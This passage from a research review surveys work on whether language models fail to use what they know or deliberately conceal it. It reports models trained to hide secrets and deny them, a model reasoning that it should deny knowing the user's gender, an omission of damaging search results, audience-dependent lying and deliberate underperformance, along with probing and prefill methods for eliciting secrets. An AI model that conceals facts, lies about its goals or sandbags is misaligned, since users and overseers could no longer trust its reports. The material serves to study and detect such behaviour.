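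The other tests fit both explanations. When the researchers interrupted an agent as it found the file and asked whether anything it had seen might be relevant, use of the file rose from 37% to 53%. That question could have worked as a reminder or as permission. Engländer and colleagues argue that deliberate avoidance would not decrease with more reasoning, but an agent that reasons longer could conclude that the file is allowed.

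The paper therefore shows that agents rarely state a suspicion, and that failure to register the solution is the more likely explanation on Terminal-Bench. It doesn't distinguish between the two explanations on AppWorld, where the rate was lowest and the command was always labelled as the solution. A direct test would compare runs where the user tells the agent it may use anything it finds with runs where the user doesn't.

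### Computing the right move and making another

In a bandit problem, the instructions ask the agent to use the information it gathers, so using it can't look like cheating. The agent faces several buttons, and each gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the agent doesn't know. It has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. The greedy choice is to press the button with the highest average reward so far. This can be a mistake, because an untried button might have a higher average.

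Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to follow a standard rule for this problem, the upper confidence bound (UCB). The model first had to write out the rule, then compute a score for every button, and finally press the button with the highest score. In the form the model wrote, the score of button $a$ is

$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_a}},$$

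where $\bar r_a$ is the button's average reward so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is larger for buttons that the agent has pressed less often, and infinite for an untried one, so the rule always tries every button before it repeats any.

In the published example, the agent had pressed blue four times and green seven times. The correct scores are about 1.58 for blue and 1.62 for green. The agent got some of the arithmetic wrong but still put green ahead of blue, and it correctly gave the buttons it hadn't tried a score of infinity. It then wrote that it would explore the untried buttons later and that green had the highest score, and it pressed green.

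The researchers ran 64 such problems. They counted the model's reasoning as correct if it computed the highest score for the button that really had the highest score, even if the numbers were slightly off. By this measure, 87% of the reasoning was correct, yet the model usually made the greedy choice.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. In the introduction, 64% of actions were greedy when the reasoning was correct, but in the results section 58% were greedy and 21% optimal. An appendix gives the share of correct reasoning as 89% instead of 87%. Treating the 58% as a share of all presses doesn't explain the 64% either, because it would then be 67% of the presses with correct reasoning. In every version, the greedy choice is more common than the optimal one.

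Schmied and colleagues called a press greedy if the button had the highest score among those already tried but wasn't the best choice overall. Once an agent has tried every button, the highest-scoring tried button is also the best choice overall, so all the greedy errors must have happened while at least one button was untried. Then the model could get the reasoning right just by giving an untried button a score of infinity, which is much easier than computing the scores. The 87% is therefore weak evidence that the model could apply the whole rule. But the model did fail to act on its own reasoning, because it wrote that the untried buttons came first and then didn't press them.

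Another result supports this reading. When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, its results came close to those of the UCB rule. It could choose well among options it had seen, but it kept failing to gather missing information.

Smaller models were more likely to repeat a frequent action, even if its reward was low. When the history in the prompt repeated one button many times, Gemma 2 2B chose that button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing patterns.

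### Training on the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B models on their own reasoning. A model reasoned, pressed a button and received a reward, and training made reasoning that led to higher rewards more likely. After training, both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. With ten buttons, the share that the 2B model tried at least once rose by about 12 percentage points, to roughly half. A 1-point bonus for pressing an untried button raised that share to about 70%. Without reasoning before each press, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained one that could reason.

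The paper concludes that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, the difference between how often a model states or computes the right action and how often it takes that action. But the researchers report the gap only for the 27B model without this training, so they don't show that it shrank. The trained models tried more buttons, which suggests that it did, but they could have learned to explore more without getting better at following their own computations.

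*PaperGuide* (2026) measured the gap in a trained model, using a three-button version of the test. The original Qwen2.5-7B computed the right choice in 13.7% of steps and took it in 41.6% of those. A version trained to read research papers computed it in 16.5% of steps and took it in 50.3% of those. The paper presents this as a smaller gap, but both versions computed the right choice and then made a different one in about 8% of all steps. Random guessing would pick the right button a third of the time, so the 13.7% figure probably means that most responses contained no usable computation. These results are weak evidence that training made the model act on what it had worked out.

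An agent can avoid this problem by using software when an exact rule determines the right action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can write an algorithm and have an external program execute it. A program that pressed the button with the highest score wouldn't postpone the untried ones. This approach doesn't help an agent decide whether an unexpected file matters, because no one has written a rule for that.

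### Wrong diagnosis or wrong response?

When an agent performs badly in a more realistic job, we can't tell from the result alone whether it misread the situation or read it correctly and responded badly. Comparing it with a perfectly informed decision-maker doesn't help, because even an agent that made the best possible use of its information would do worse than the decision-maker.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) addresses this with a reference policy that is given only the information the agent has. The agents run an importer's ordering desk for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, including demand, port congestion and Suez Canal closures, affect costs. Each week, the agent reads noisy symptoms of them, such as how long ships are waiting for a berth, then explains its decision in writing and places an order. Shipping by sea usually costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks,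 air freight costs $15 a unit, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

For each hidden condition $i$, the reference policy computes

$$b_t^i = \Pr(x_t^i \mid y_1^i, \dots, y_t^i),$$

the probability of each possible state $x_t^i$ in week $t$, given the symptoms $y^i$ so far. It then simulates about 200 possible futures from these probabilities and takes the action that is cheapest on average. The other benchmark is a simple rule that orders up to a fixed stock level every week and ignores all the symptoms. If the costs of the simple rule, the agent and the reference policy are $C_{\text{rule}}$, $C_{\text{agent}}$ and $C_{\text{ref}}$, the agent's skill is

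$$\frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{ref}}}.$$

In one simulation, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Its skill was therefore 0.26, meaning it saved about a quarter of what the reference policy saved by using the symptoms.

Another model read the weekly explanations and recorded which problems the agent named. Four models each ran the same 50 simulations. In the table, a diagnosed week is one in which a condition was causing trouble and the agent named the condition.

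| Model | Problems named | Average skill | Ran out of stock in diagnosed weeks | Ran out in undiagnosed weeks with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models named nearly the same share of problems, usually in the week each problem began, but their costs were very different. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro named problems slightly faster than the other two but did worse on average than a rule that ignored every symptom, so differences in noticing problems can't explain the difference in costs.

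Stockouts are a poor measure of the gap. All four models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had diagnosed the problem than in weeks when they had not, most likely because severe problems are easier to notice and also more likely to cause stockouts. A shortage can also result from an order the agent placed weeks earlier, before the problem began.

The logs contain both failures to use information and overreactions to it. In one simulation, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised in week 16 that the port was congested and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had no stock left, but it still ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit. It didn't take into account that those units were stuck behind the congestion it had reported. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week closure of the canal, but then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew goods in and ordered 80 units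 on top of 117 already on the way, when demand was about 20 a week. This was an overreaction rather than unused knowledge, because the diagnosis did affect its actions.

Diagnosis and response are also less clearly separated than Deb and Krishnan suggest. The reference policy uses the true probabilities that govern the simulation, such as how long congestion tends to last, while the agents get only a verbal description. An agent that names port congestion may still misjudge how long it will continue, which would be a failure of inference. The result is good evidence that the models' differences in performance didn't come from how well they noticed problems, but weaker evidence that everything they lost came from failing to act on what they knew.

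The gap also appears outside this setting and without grading written explanations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a gap between beliefs and actions in strategic games, both for beliefs that a probe reads from the model's activations and for beliefs the model has put into words.

Making an agent act more readily is not a general remedy either. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, the study of cancer care, part of the gap came from models that listed the right treatment among two or three acceptable ones and then asked for more information instead of choosing. But the models that committed to a treatment more readily often chose the wrong one.

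### Deciding whether to use a tool

*From Knowing to Acting* shows the same problem in tool use, where thinking seemed to close the gap almost completely. The researchers gave agents 1,076 tasks. Some required outside tools, such as a source of live data, and others, such as translating a text, did not. In one test, the agent listed the tools it would need without doing the task. In the other, it did the task, and the researchers recorded which tools it called. The table compares the plain and thinking versions of Qwen3-235B.

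| Type of task | Measure | Plain version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed | Judged correctly | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| Tools needed | Acted correctly | 54.5% | 94.5% |
| No tools needed | Judged correctly | 8.0% | 24.6% |
| No tools needed | Acted correctly | 45.2% | 18.3% |

On tasks that needed tools, the gap fell from 42.6 percentage points to 2.0, and the share of tasks on which the model judged correctly and then acted wrongly fell from 43.9% to 4.3%. The smaller gap therefore didn't come from errors in the two directions cancelling out.

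The lower half of the table makes this less impressive. The plain version answered that it needed tools even for most tasks that required none, so its 97.1% on the other tasks mostly reflects a default answer that was correct there. The thinking version also called tools on about 82% of the tasks that required none, compared with about 55% for the plain version. Calling tools more often, regardless of the task, raises a model's score when every task needs one and lowers it when none does. Thinking may have helped the model act on its judgement, but much of the improvement could come from calling tools more often.

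Other models show the same limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking correctly judged that it needed no tool but called one anyway on 42% of the tasks that required none, compared with 23% without thinking. DeepSeek-R1, which also thinks before it acts, still had a gap of 44.5 points on tasks that needed tools.

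## How can unused knowledge be told apart from deliberate concealment?

A model will use previously unused knowledge when the task calls for it, whoever is asking, whereas deliberate concealment depends on who would learn the information or what would happen if they did.

In the sales report example, let $D(r, a)$ be the chance that the model mentions the mismatch when it gets request $r$ from audience $a$. Suppose it mentions the mismatch in 5% of grammar edits and in 95% of answers to "Do these figures agree?", and that both rates are the same for the finance director and for an auditor. Then the knowledge was merely unused. But suppose it answers the auditor's question correctly 95% of the time and the director's only 40% of the time, because the director dislikes corrections. That is concealment:

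$$D(\text{question}, \text{director}) < D(\text{question}, \text{auditor}).$$

The comparison is only fair if both people have the same use for the information. A model that explains the mismatch to an auditor but not to a typesetter may just be judging what each needs.

Concealment in this sense is broader than lying. According to Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false or does not believe to be true. A model can conceal the mismatch without making such a statement, by returning the text with only its commas corrected.

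A human simulator, a reporter that says what a human judge would believe, falls between disuse and concealment. It misreports whenever the evidence fools the judge, so asking it directly doesn't bring out the truth, but it need not be trying to deceive anyone. Its answers depend on what the judge can see, so if that evidence stays the same, it should give the same answer whether the truth would lead to praise or to a shutdown.

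### Habit or aim

A system can also respond to its audience without predicting what the audience will believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through its shape. An opossum that plays dead is reacting to a threat by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the other players will believe, and would play differently if they believed something else.

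Smith and colleagues compare a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice to an opossum playing dead. The model's answers depend on who is asking, but it has probably just learned a response to a name. To show how such cases could be investigated, they give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a researcher could tell the model that Alice already knows the right answer. If the wrong answers are a learned reflex, they should continue, whereas a model trying to keep Alice ignorant would no longer have a reason to give them.

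The distinction matters because developers can measure a reflex and train it away with ordinary methods. A system that deceives strategically might detect the measurement and behave well until it ends.

### What each test can show

The table gives the result to expect from each cause.

| Test | Unused knowledge | Human simulator | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | States the fact | States what the judge would believe | Denies or evades |
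| Reward disclosure | Discloses more | Still wrong where the judge is fooled | May disclose more, or only what others would find anyway |
| Vary the audience or the stakes | No change | Changes only with what the audience would believe | Changes, unless it hides the fact from everyone |
| Look for use of the fact elsewhere | May use it, and admits knowing it | May use it while reporting the judge's view | Uses it and denies knowing it |
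| Look inside the model | The fact may be present, with no sign of withholding | The fact is present, and the answer may or may not register as false | The fact and signs of withholding, if the model calls the fact up |

No single test separates all three. For instance, a direct question can't distinguish concealment from the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured, because a model that can't retrieve a fact will also output that it doesn't know. Letting the model think first or offering it several possible answers helps distinguish the two, since both methods make recall easier.

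### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can test whether a method uncovers a secret only if they already know the secret. For *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) therefore built model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw or secret. They named theirs after Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each on conversations in which an assistant gave hints about one word and a user guessed wrongly. The word never appeared in the training conversations or the prompt, so each model had to infer it from the hints.

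Asking for the word outright never worked. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret word is", and let the model continue. Before any hints were given, this produced the word in at least one of ten attempts for 15% of the models. After three rounds of the game, it did so for 70%. They also used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. For 75% of the models, the secret word was among the five highest-scoring tokens in at least one of ten attempts. But a separate model that only read the hints guessed the word for 95% of the models, so this secret was not well hidden.

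A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), kept the secret word and added two subtler secrets. In one, Llama 3.3 70B received an ordinary question with an instruction encoded in Base64, such as an instruction to answer in the style of a telegram. It followed the instruction but refused to reveal it. In the other, Gemma 2 9B answered as though it knew the user's gender. Asked how much iron the user needed, one version gave the recommendation for women and another the recommendation for men, but both claimed not to know the user's gender. All the models did well on separate tasks that required the secret, about as well as models that had the secret in their prompt.

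A smaller model then acted as auditor. It read one exchange, plus whatever a given method had extracted, and guessed the secret. These are the results when the prompt demanded the secret directly:

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Secret instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
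| Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| A reply that the researchers had begun | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| A user message that the researchers had begun | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, and random guessing would get the gender right 50% of the time. The figures for the instruction are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses. In the last row, the researchers wrote the start of the user's next message, such as "Yes, it's:", and let the model finish it. This may work because the models learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant.

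The secret word was hard to elicit with any method, apparently because training had suppressed the English word itself. A model whose word was "gold" would often complete the sentence with another word, such as "secret". It revealed its word much more often when the researchers wrote the start of its reply and also asked for the word in another language.

The internal methods failed on the secret word when the prompt demanded it. On those prompts, the logit lens raised the auditor's success only from 1% to 4%, compared with 42% to 84% when the prompt asked for a hint. A model needs the secret to write a hint, but it can refuse a demand without recalling the secret. Finding no trace of a secret during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model has nothing to hide, and the result looks much like that from a model that failed to recall the fact.

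### Using a fact while denying it

According to Smith and colleagues, the most convincing evidence of deception is an action that contradicts what the system claims to believe. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give a clear example in *Did you lie?* from a model they trained to treat the user as female. When asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". But when asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information about that. Its thinking before this reply included "I should deny knowing the user's gender in my text output".

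The translation shows that the model can use the fact, and the thinking shows that it had recalled the fact when it denied knowing it, so disuse is an unlikely explanation for the denial. This is weaker evidence that the model aimed to conceal the fact, because Cooney and colleagues had trained it on transcripts that contained this kind of reasoning, which it may only have learned to reproduce.

A model can also use a fact and fail to mention it without any motive for secrecy. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments that planted a reason in a model's thinking for leaving an expected item, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and others were extreme, such as a hatred of humans. The planted reasons influenced the answers, but the models did not disclose them. A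 model might be hiding an embarrassing motive, or it might be unable to tell what influenced it. Comparing mild reasons with extreme ones helps distinguish these explanations, because a model has much less cause to hide a mild reason.

This test can't rule out a human simulator either, because the SmartVault's predictor also uses a fact that its reporter gets wrong.

### Censored models as a natural test

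Models from Chinese developers often refuse to answer or make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, because their training discourages them from discussing these subjects. They sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used these models, which were not made to keep secrets for an experiment, to test ways of eliciting the truth.

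The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. For comparison, they collected more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, and had another model verify them. Each censored model answered every question ten times. The table shows average percentages for single answers.

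| Model | Prompt | Facts mentioned | Answers contradicting a fact | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Question only | 44.9 | 36.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Told to be completely honest | 57.2 | 35.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 earlier questions and answers | 72.3 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Question only | 14.1 | 45.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Told to be a neutral encyclopedia | 17.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 |
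| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 16 earlier questions and answers | 33.7 | 48.4 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Question only | 14.8 | 37.6 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 earlier questions and answers | 74.4 | 13.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Question only | 25.4 | 43.8 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16 earlier questions and answers | 45.2 | 31.0 | 8.2 |

The 16 questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the same model had given the truthful answers. Neither the questions nor the answers supplied any of the censored facts, so the additional facts must have come from the models themselves. For the same reason, the results of fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated matters are good evidence of latent knowledge. This fine-tuning raised the share of facts that the 8B model revealed over ten answers from 26% to 73%. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that tended to produce falsehoods,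 so the rates of false answers don't show how often these models mislead people in general.

The models could also recognise their own false answers. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship, flagged 90% and 6%. The smaller Qwen model flagged 96% and 29% of its own answers when they were presented as another model's. But when the researchers asked it directly whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased, it said yes for only 21% of the untruthful answers and 52% of the truthful ones. A lack of knowledge can't explain this, because the model judged the same kind of answer much better when it was attributed to another model.

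The questions asked for these facts, so they were not merely unused, but it is less certain that the models were concealing them. Casademunt and colleagues varied the prompt but not who was asking or what would follow from an answer, so the silence may depend only on the subject. Training could have produced a reflex like the one triggered by Alice's name, in which case any intent to conceal would belong to the people who chose the training data. One observation does suggest concealment by the model. After the 16 examples, DeepSeek-R1 often noted in its thinking that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, and this seemed to make it more likely to answer. That would be a judgement about the person asking, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

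### Changing the audience and the stakes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained a model whose behaviour depended on the audience. When its instructions described the user as a business customer, it answered questions about computer chips by steering the user towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company. When they described the user as a free-tier customer, it behaved like the original model. In both cases, it denied having any such goal.

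The model lied to the business customer when it denied having a hidden goal, but its denial to the free user may have been honest. A probe trained to detect statements that a model believes to be false flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, no method would reveal the goal to an auditor who examined the model only in the free setting.

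Researchers can also vary how bad the consequences of honesty would be. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models choosing between honesty and deception favoured honesty about 80% of the time, but tended to do so less often as the consequences got worse. We would expect this pattern from concealment but not from disuse, because worse consequences don't make a fact harder to recall or less relevant to the question.

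Such experiments only work if the model takes the described situation seriously. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a published test scenario in which it played a secret service agent questioned by the president about a security breach. It answered falsely, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as though writing a story. When the researchers asked who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. A false answer in a story deceives nobody. (A model may also suspect a test without saying so.)

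A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise, which suggests that it had accepted the claim. Someone comparing its answers with and without the prompt might wrongly conclude that it was lying about its identity. Researchers making such a comparison should therefore change only the model's incentive to lie, and check that its beliefs stay the same.

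### Signs of withholding inside the model

A text-only test can't tell a true denial from a false one if the words are the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, though only one of them had it. With the models' thinking removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUC of 0.995. They had trained the probe on about 153,000 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant contradicted something established earlier, so the labelling didn't require knowing what the model privately believed.

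Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two that held a secret about the user's gender. A much simpler measure did about as well. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and took the difference between its scores for the two possible replies. This logit margin had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. As with the logic problems that Villuri and colleagues studied, most of the signal was already in the output scores, even when the model's text did not reveal it.

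Cooney and colleagues had obtained much worse results. Three detectors that did not read the models' thinking had a median accuracy of 81% to 85% on models that had been told to lie, but only 50% to 65% on models trained to lie. Guessing would give 50%. Part of the difference between the studies comes from the choice of thresholds, since the same detectors still had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.75 on the trained models. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used far more varied training data and probes that read many layers and tokens. But they kept only lies that another model could identify from the thinking, so they probably tested the clearest cases.

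Reading a model's reasoning cannot fully replace internal evidence. In *Think Before You Lie*, a second model read a Gemma model's reasoning, cut off before it revealed the decision, and predicted whether the decision would be honest or deceptive. The predictions were right for about 97% of honest decisions but only about 53% of deceptive ones, which is close to chance.

All these probes look for false statements, but a system can conceal something by omission without making any. Anthropic investigated such a case in Claude Opus 4.5, which it had not trained to keep a secret. According to *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a summary of the company's findings, testers gave the model invented search results that the user wouldn't see, reporting that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, amid a scandal. The model left this out and told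 the user that interpretability research was making interesting progress. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state indicated that it treated the omission as concealment or deception. Telling a deliberate omission from an oversight requires this kind of evidence, but Anthropic describes such omissions as isolated instances.

### Do trained secrets resemble real ones?

Most of these methods have only been tested on secrets that researchers planted, and a secret that emerges by itself may be quite different. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that theirs came from a single round of fine-tuning, and that a secret arising over long and varied training might be spread more widely through the network and be harder to extract. In an earlier draft, their internal methods worked unrealistically well on the secret word because narrow training had pushed all the model's activations towards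 it. They corrected this by mixing ten times as much ordinary conversation into the training data.

Trained models may also have no secret belief. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most believed the opposite of what they said. Cywiński and colleagues trained one version of their model to treat the user as female, but it assumed the user was male in 23% of unfamiliar tasks. A detector that doesn't flag such a model as lying may therefore be correct.

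Censored models provide some direct evidence for the objection. Letting a model complete the user's message was the best way to extract the instruction and the gender, but on the censored model Qwen3-32B it reduced the share of censored facts recovered over ten answers from 69% with no intervention to 54%. Starting the model's reply for it worked in both settings, but much less well on the censored models.

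The main argument for testing methods on trained secrets is that researchers can't tell whether a method has found a secret unless they already know what it is. Smith and colleagues add that establishing what a model believes is much the same problem whether the belief came from fine-tuning or ordinary training, so natural examples don't avoid it. Cooney and colleagues addressed this problem by checking whether beliefs carried over to new tasks. Their two Qwen 3.6 models acted on the intended gender in 78% of unfamiliar cases on average. Trained secrets are therefore useful for finding where a method fails, but a high success rate on them is weak evidence that the method would work on a secret nobody planted.

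### Why the diagnosis matters

If knowledge is merely unused, a better prompt may be enough to elicit it. Ahn and colleagues found that a simple hint sometimes worked for their flawed questions. A system that withholds information may respond to a similar prompt by withholding it in another way. When Casademunt and colleagues told the 8B Qwen model to act as a neutral encyclopedia, it contradicted the facts less often, but its refusals rose from 18% to 35%.

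Eliciting knowledge with a prompt doesn't prove that the knowledge was merely unused. DeepSeek-R1 denied or avoided certain facts when asked, but sixteen examples in the prompt brought out most of them. In the smaller Qwen models, even examples of ordinary conversation made the answers more honest, so the examples may have worked mainly by disrupting a habit of refusal.

Another risk of rewarding disclosure is that a system that conceals its errors can look like one that never learned to mention them. Suppose a developer gives a system one point for every error it reports in its own work. A system that had never learned to mention errors should start reporting them, including some that the developer would have missed. A concealing system could get nearly as many points by reporting only the errors that the developer was going to find anyway. The number of reports would rise in both cases,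 so to tell them apart, the developer would need to know about some errors that the system had reason to think nobody could discover.

The same ambiguity affects tests of ability. A low score may mean that a system lacks an ability, that it has the ability but the prompt didn't elicit it, or that it is deliberately underperforming to avoid the consequences of a high score. Better prompts help in the second case but may not help in the third, and the developer would then mistake the low score for the limit of the system's ability.

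Asking a system about its performance may not show whether it is concealing knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model trained to do badly in mathematics and to deny it. Their probe barely distinguished the model's false denials from honest ones (AUC 0.63), but did much better when the conversation included an example of the behaviour (AUC 0.93). They think the model may not have believed it had the goal of doing badly until it saw the example. If so, its earlier denials were sincere, and even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged them.

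## Can a probe find the truth where people cannot check it?

Probes can often find the right answer inside a model that outputs a wrong one, even on questions harder than the ones they were trained on. But no one has shown that they can do this when people can't check the answers. On questions with known answers, a probe that tracks the truth can give the same answers as one that tracks something else, such as what experts believe.

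### How a truth probe works

A linear truth probe learns from statements that people have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." A researcher runs each statement through a model and records one layer's activations at the last token, where attention can gather information from the whole sentence. In the version used by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the probe then computes the probability that the statement is true:

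$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w^\top (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for the statement, $\mu$ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and $w$ is a list of weights. Training adjusts $w$ until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction because the further a statement's activations lie along it, the higher the probability that the statement is true, according to the probe. To apply the probe to a new statement, the researcher puts its activations into the same formula. If $w^\top(h - \mu)$ is 2, for example, the probability is about 0.88. The model doesn't change and doesn't have to generate text.

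The probe learns to predict the labels, including any mistakes in them. It also can't learn from statements that nobody can label. In the SmartVault, for example, people could train a probe only on scenes they understood.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It pairs each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", because otherwise the most obvious difference between the two versions would be the last word.

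A linear probe gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by always giving 0.5 for both, so the loss also includes the confidence term, which is smaller when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. The final answer depends on the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which is 0.85 in the first case, so the answer is "Yes".

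This loss does not depend on which version is true. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", its loss is 0.01, and swapping the two numbers for every question leaves the loss unchanged. CCS can therefore separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%. They suggested that logical relations such as "A and B" could identify the true group without labels, since "A and B" is true only if both parts are.

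Across ten datasets and five language models of that period, the models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after the researchers moved the threshold so that each answer came up equally often. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Moving the threshold therefore added 4.4 percentage points, slightly more than the further 4.0 points from CCS. Villuri and colleagues later found a similar pattern for logic problems.

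Prompts that began with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed at 82% to 84%. The probe seemed to detect the truth even when the output was wrong. However, models behaved similarly when the opening answers were correct, so the unusual format may have caused the drop rather than the falsehoods. When the activations came from the part of the network that produces the output, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

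### What else is consistent?

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe with $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. Its consistency term is

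$$\big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = 0,$$

and its confidence term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always zero. This probe has the lowest possible loss and reveals nothing about cats. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that one can turn any probe into a probe for any other property without changing its loss. Wherever the two disagree about a question, it's enough to replace both probabilities $p$ with $1 - p$.

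The theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent such properties or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. With these words added, CCS and two other methods that use no labels did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

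Because real data rarely contain anything so artificial, the next experiment added an opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", to a prompt that described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice deliberately misclassifying any text about a company because she dislikes capitalism, and then presented a new text without her answer. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the wrong topic that Alice would give. The other two methods still mostly found the right topic. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments.

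Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may not have been detecting Alice's beliefs. When the prompt states her opinion, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" is the same in both places. That wouldn't explain the results on the company texts, where Alice gave no opinion on the final example, although a probe might still have learned to reverse its answers for companies.

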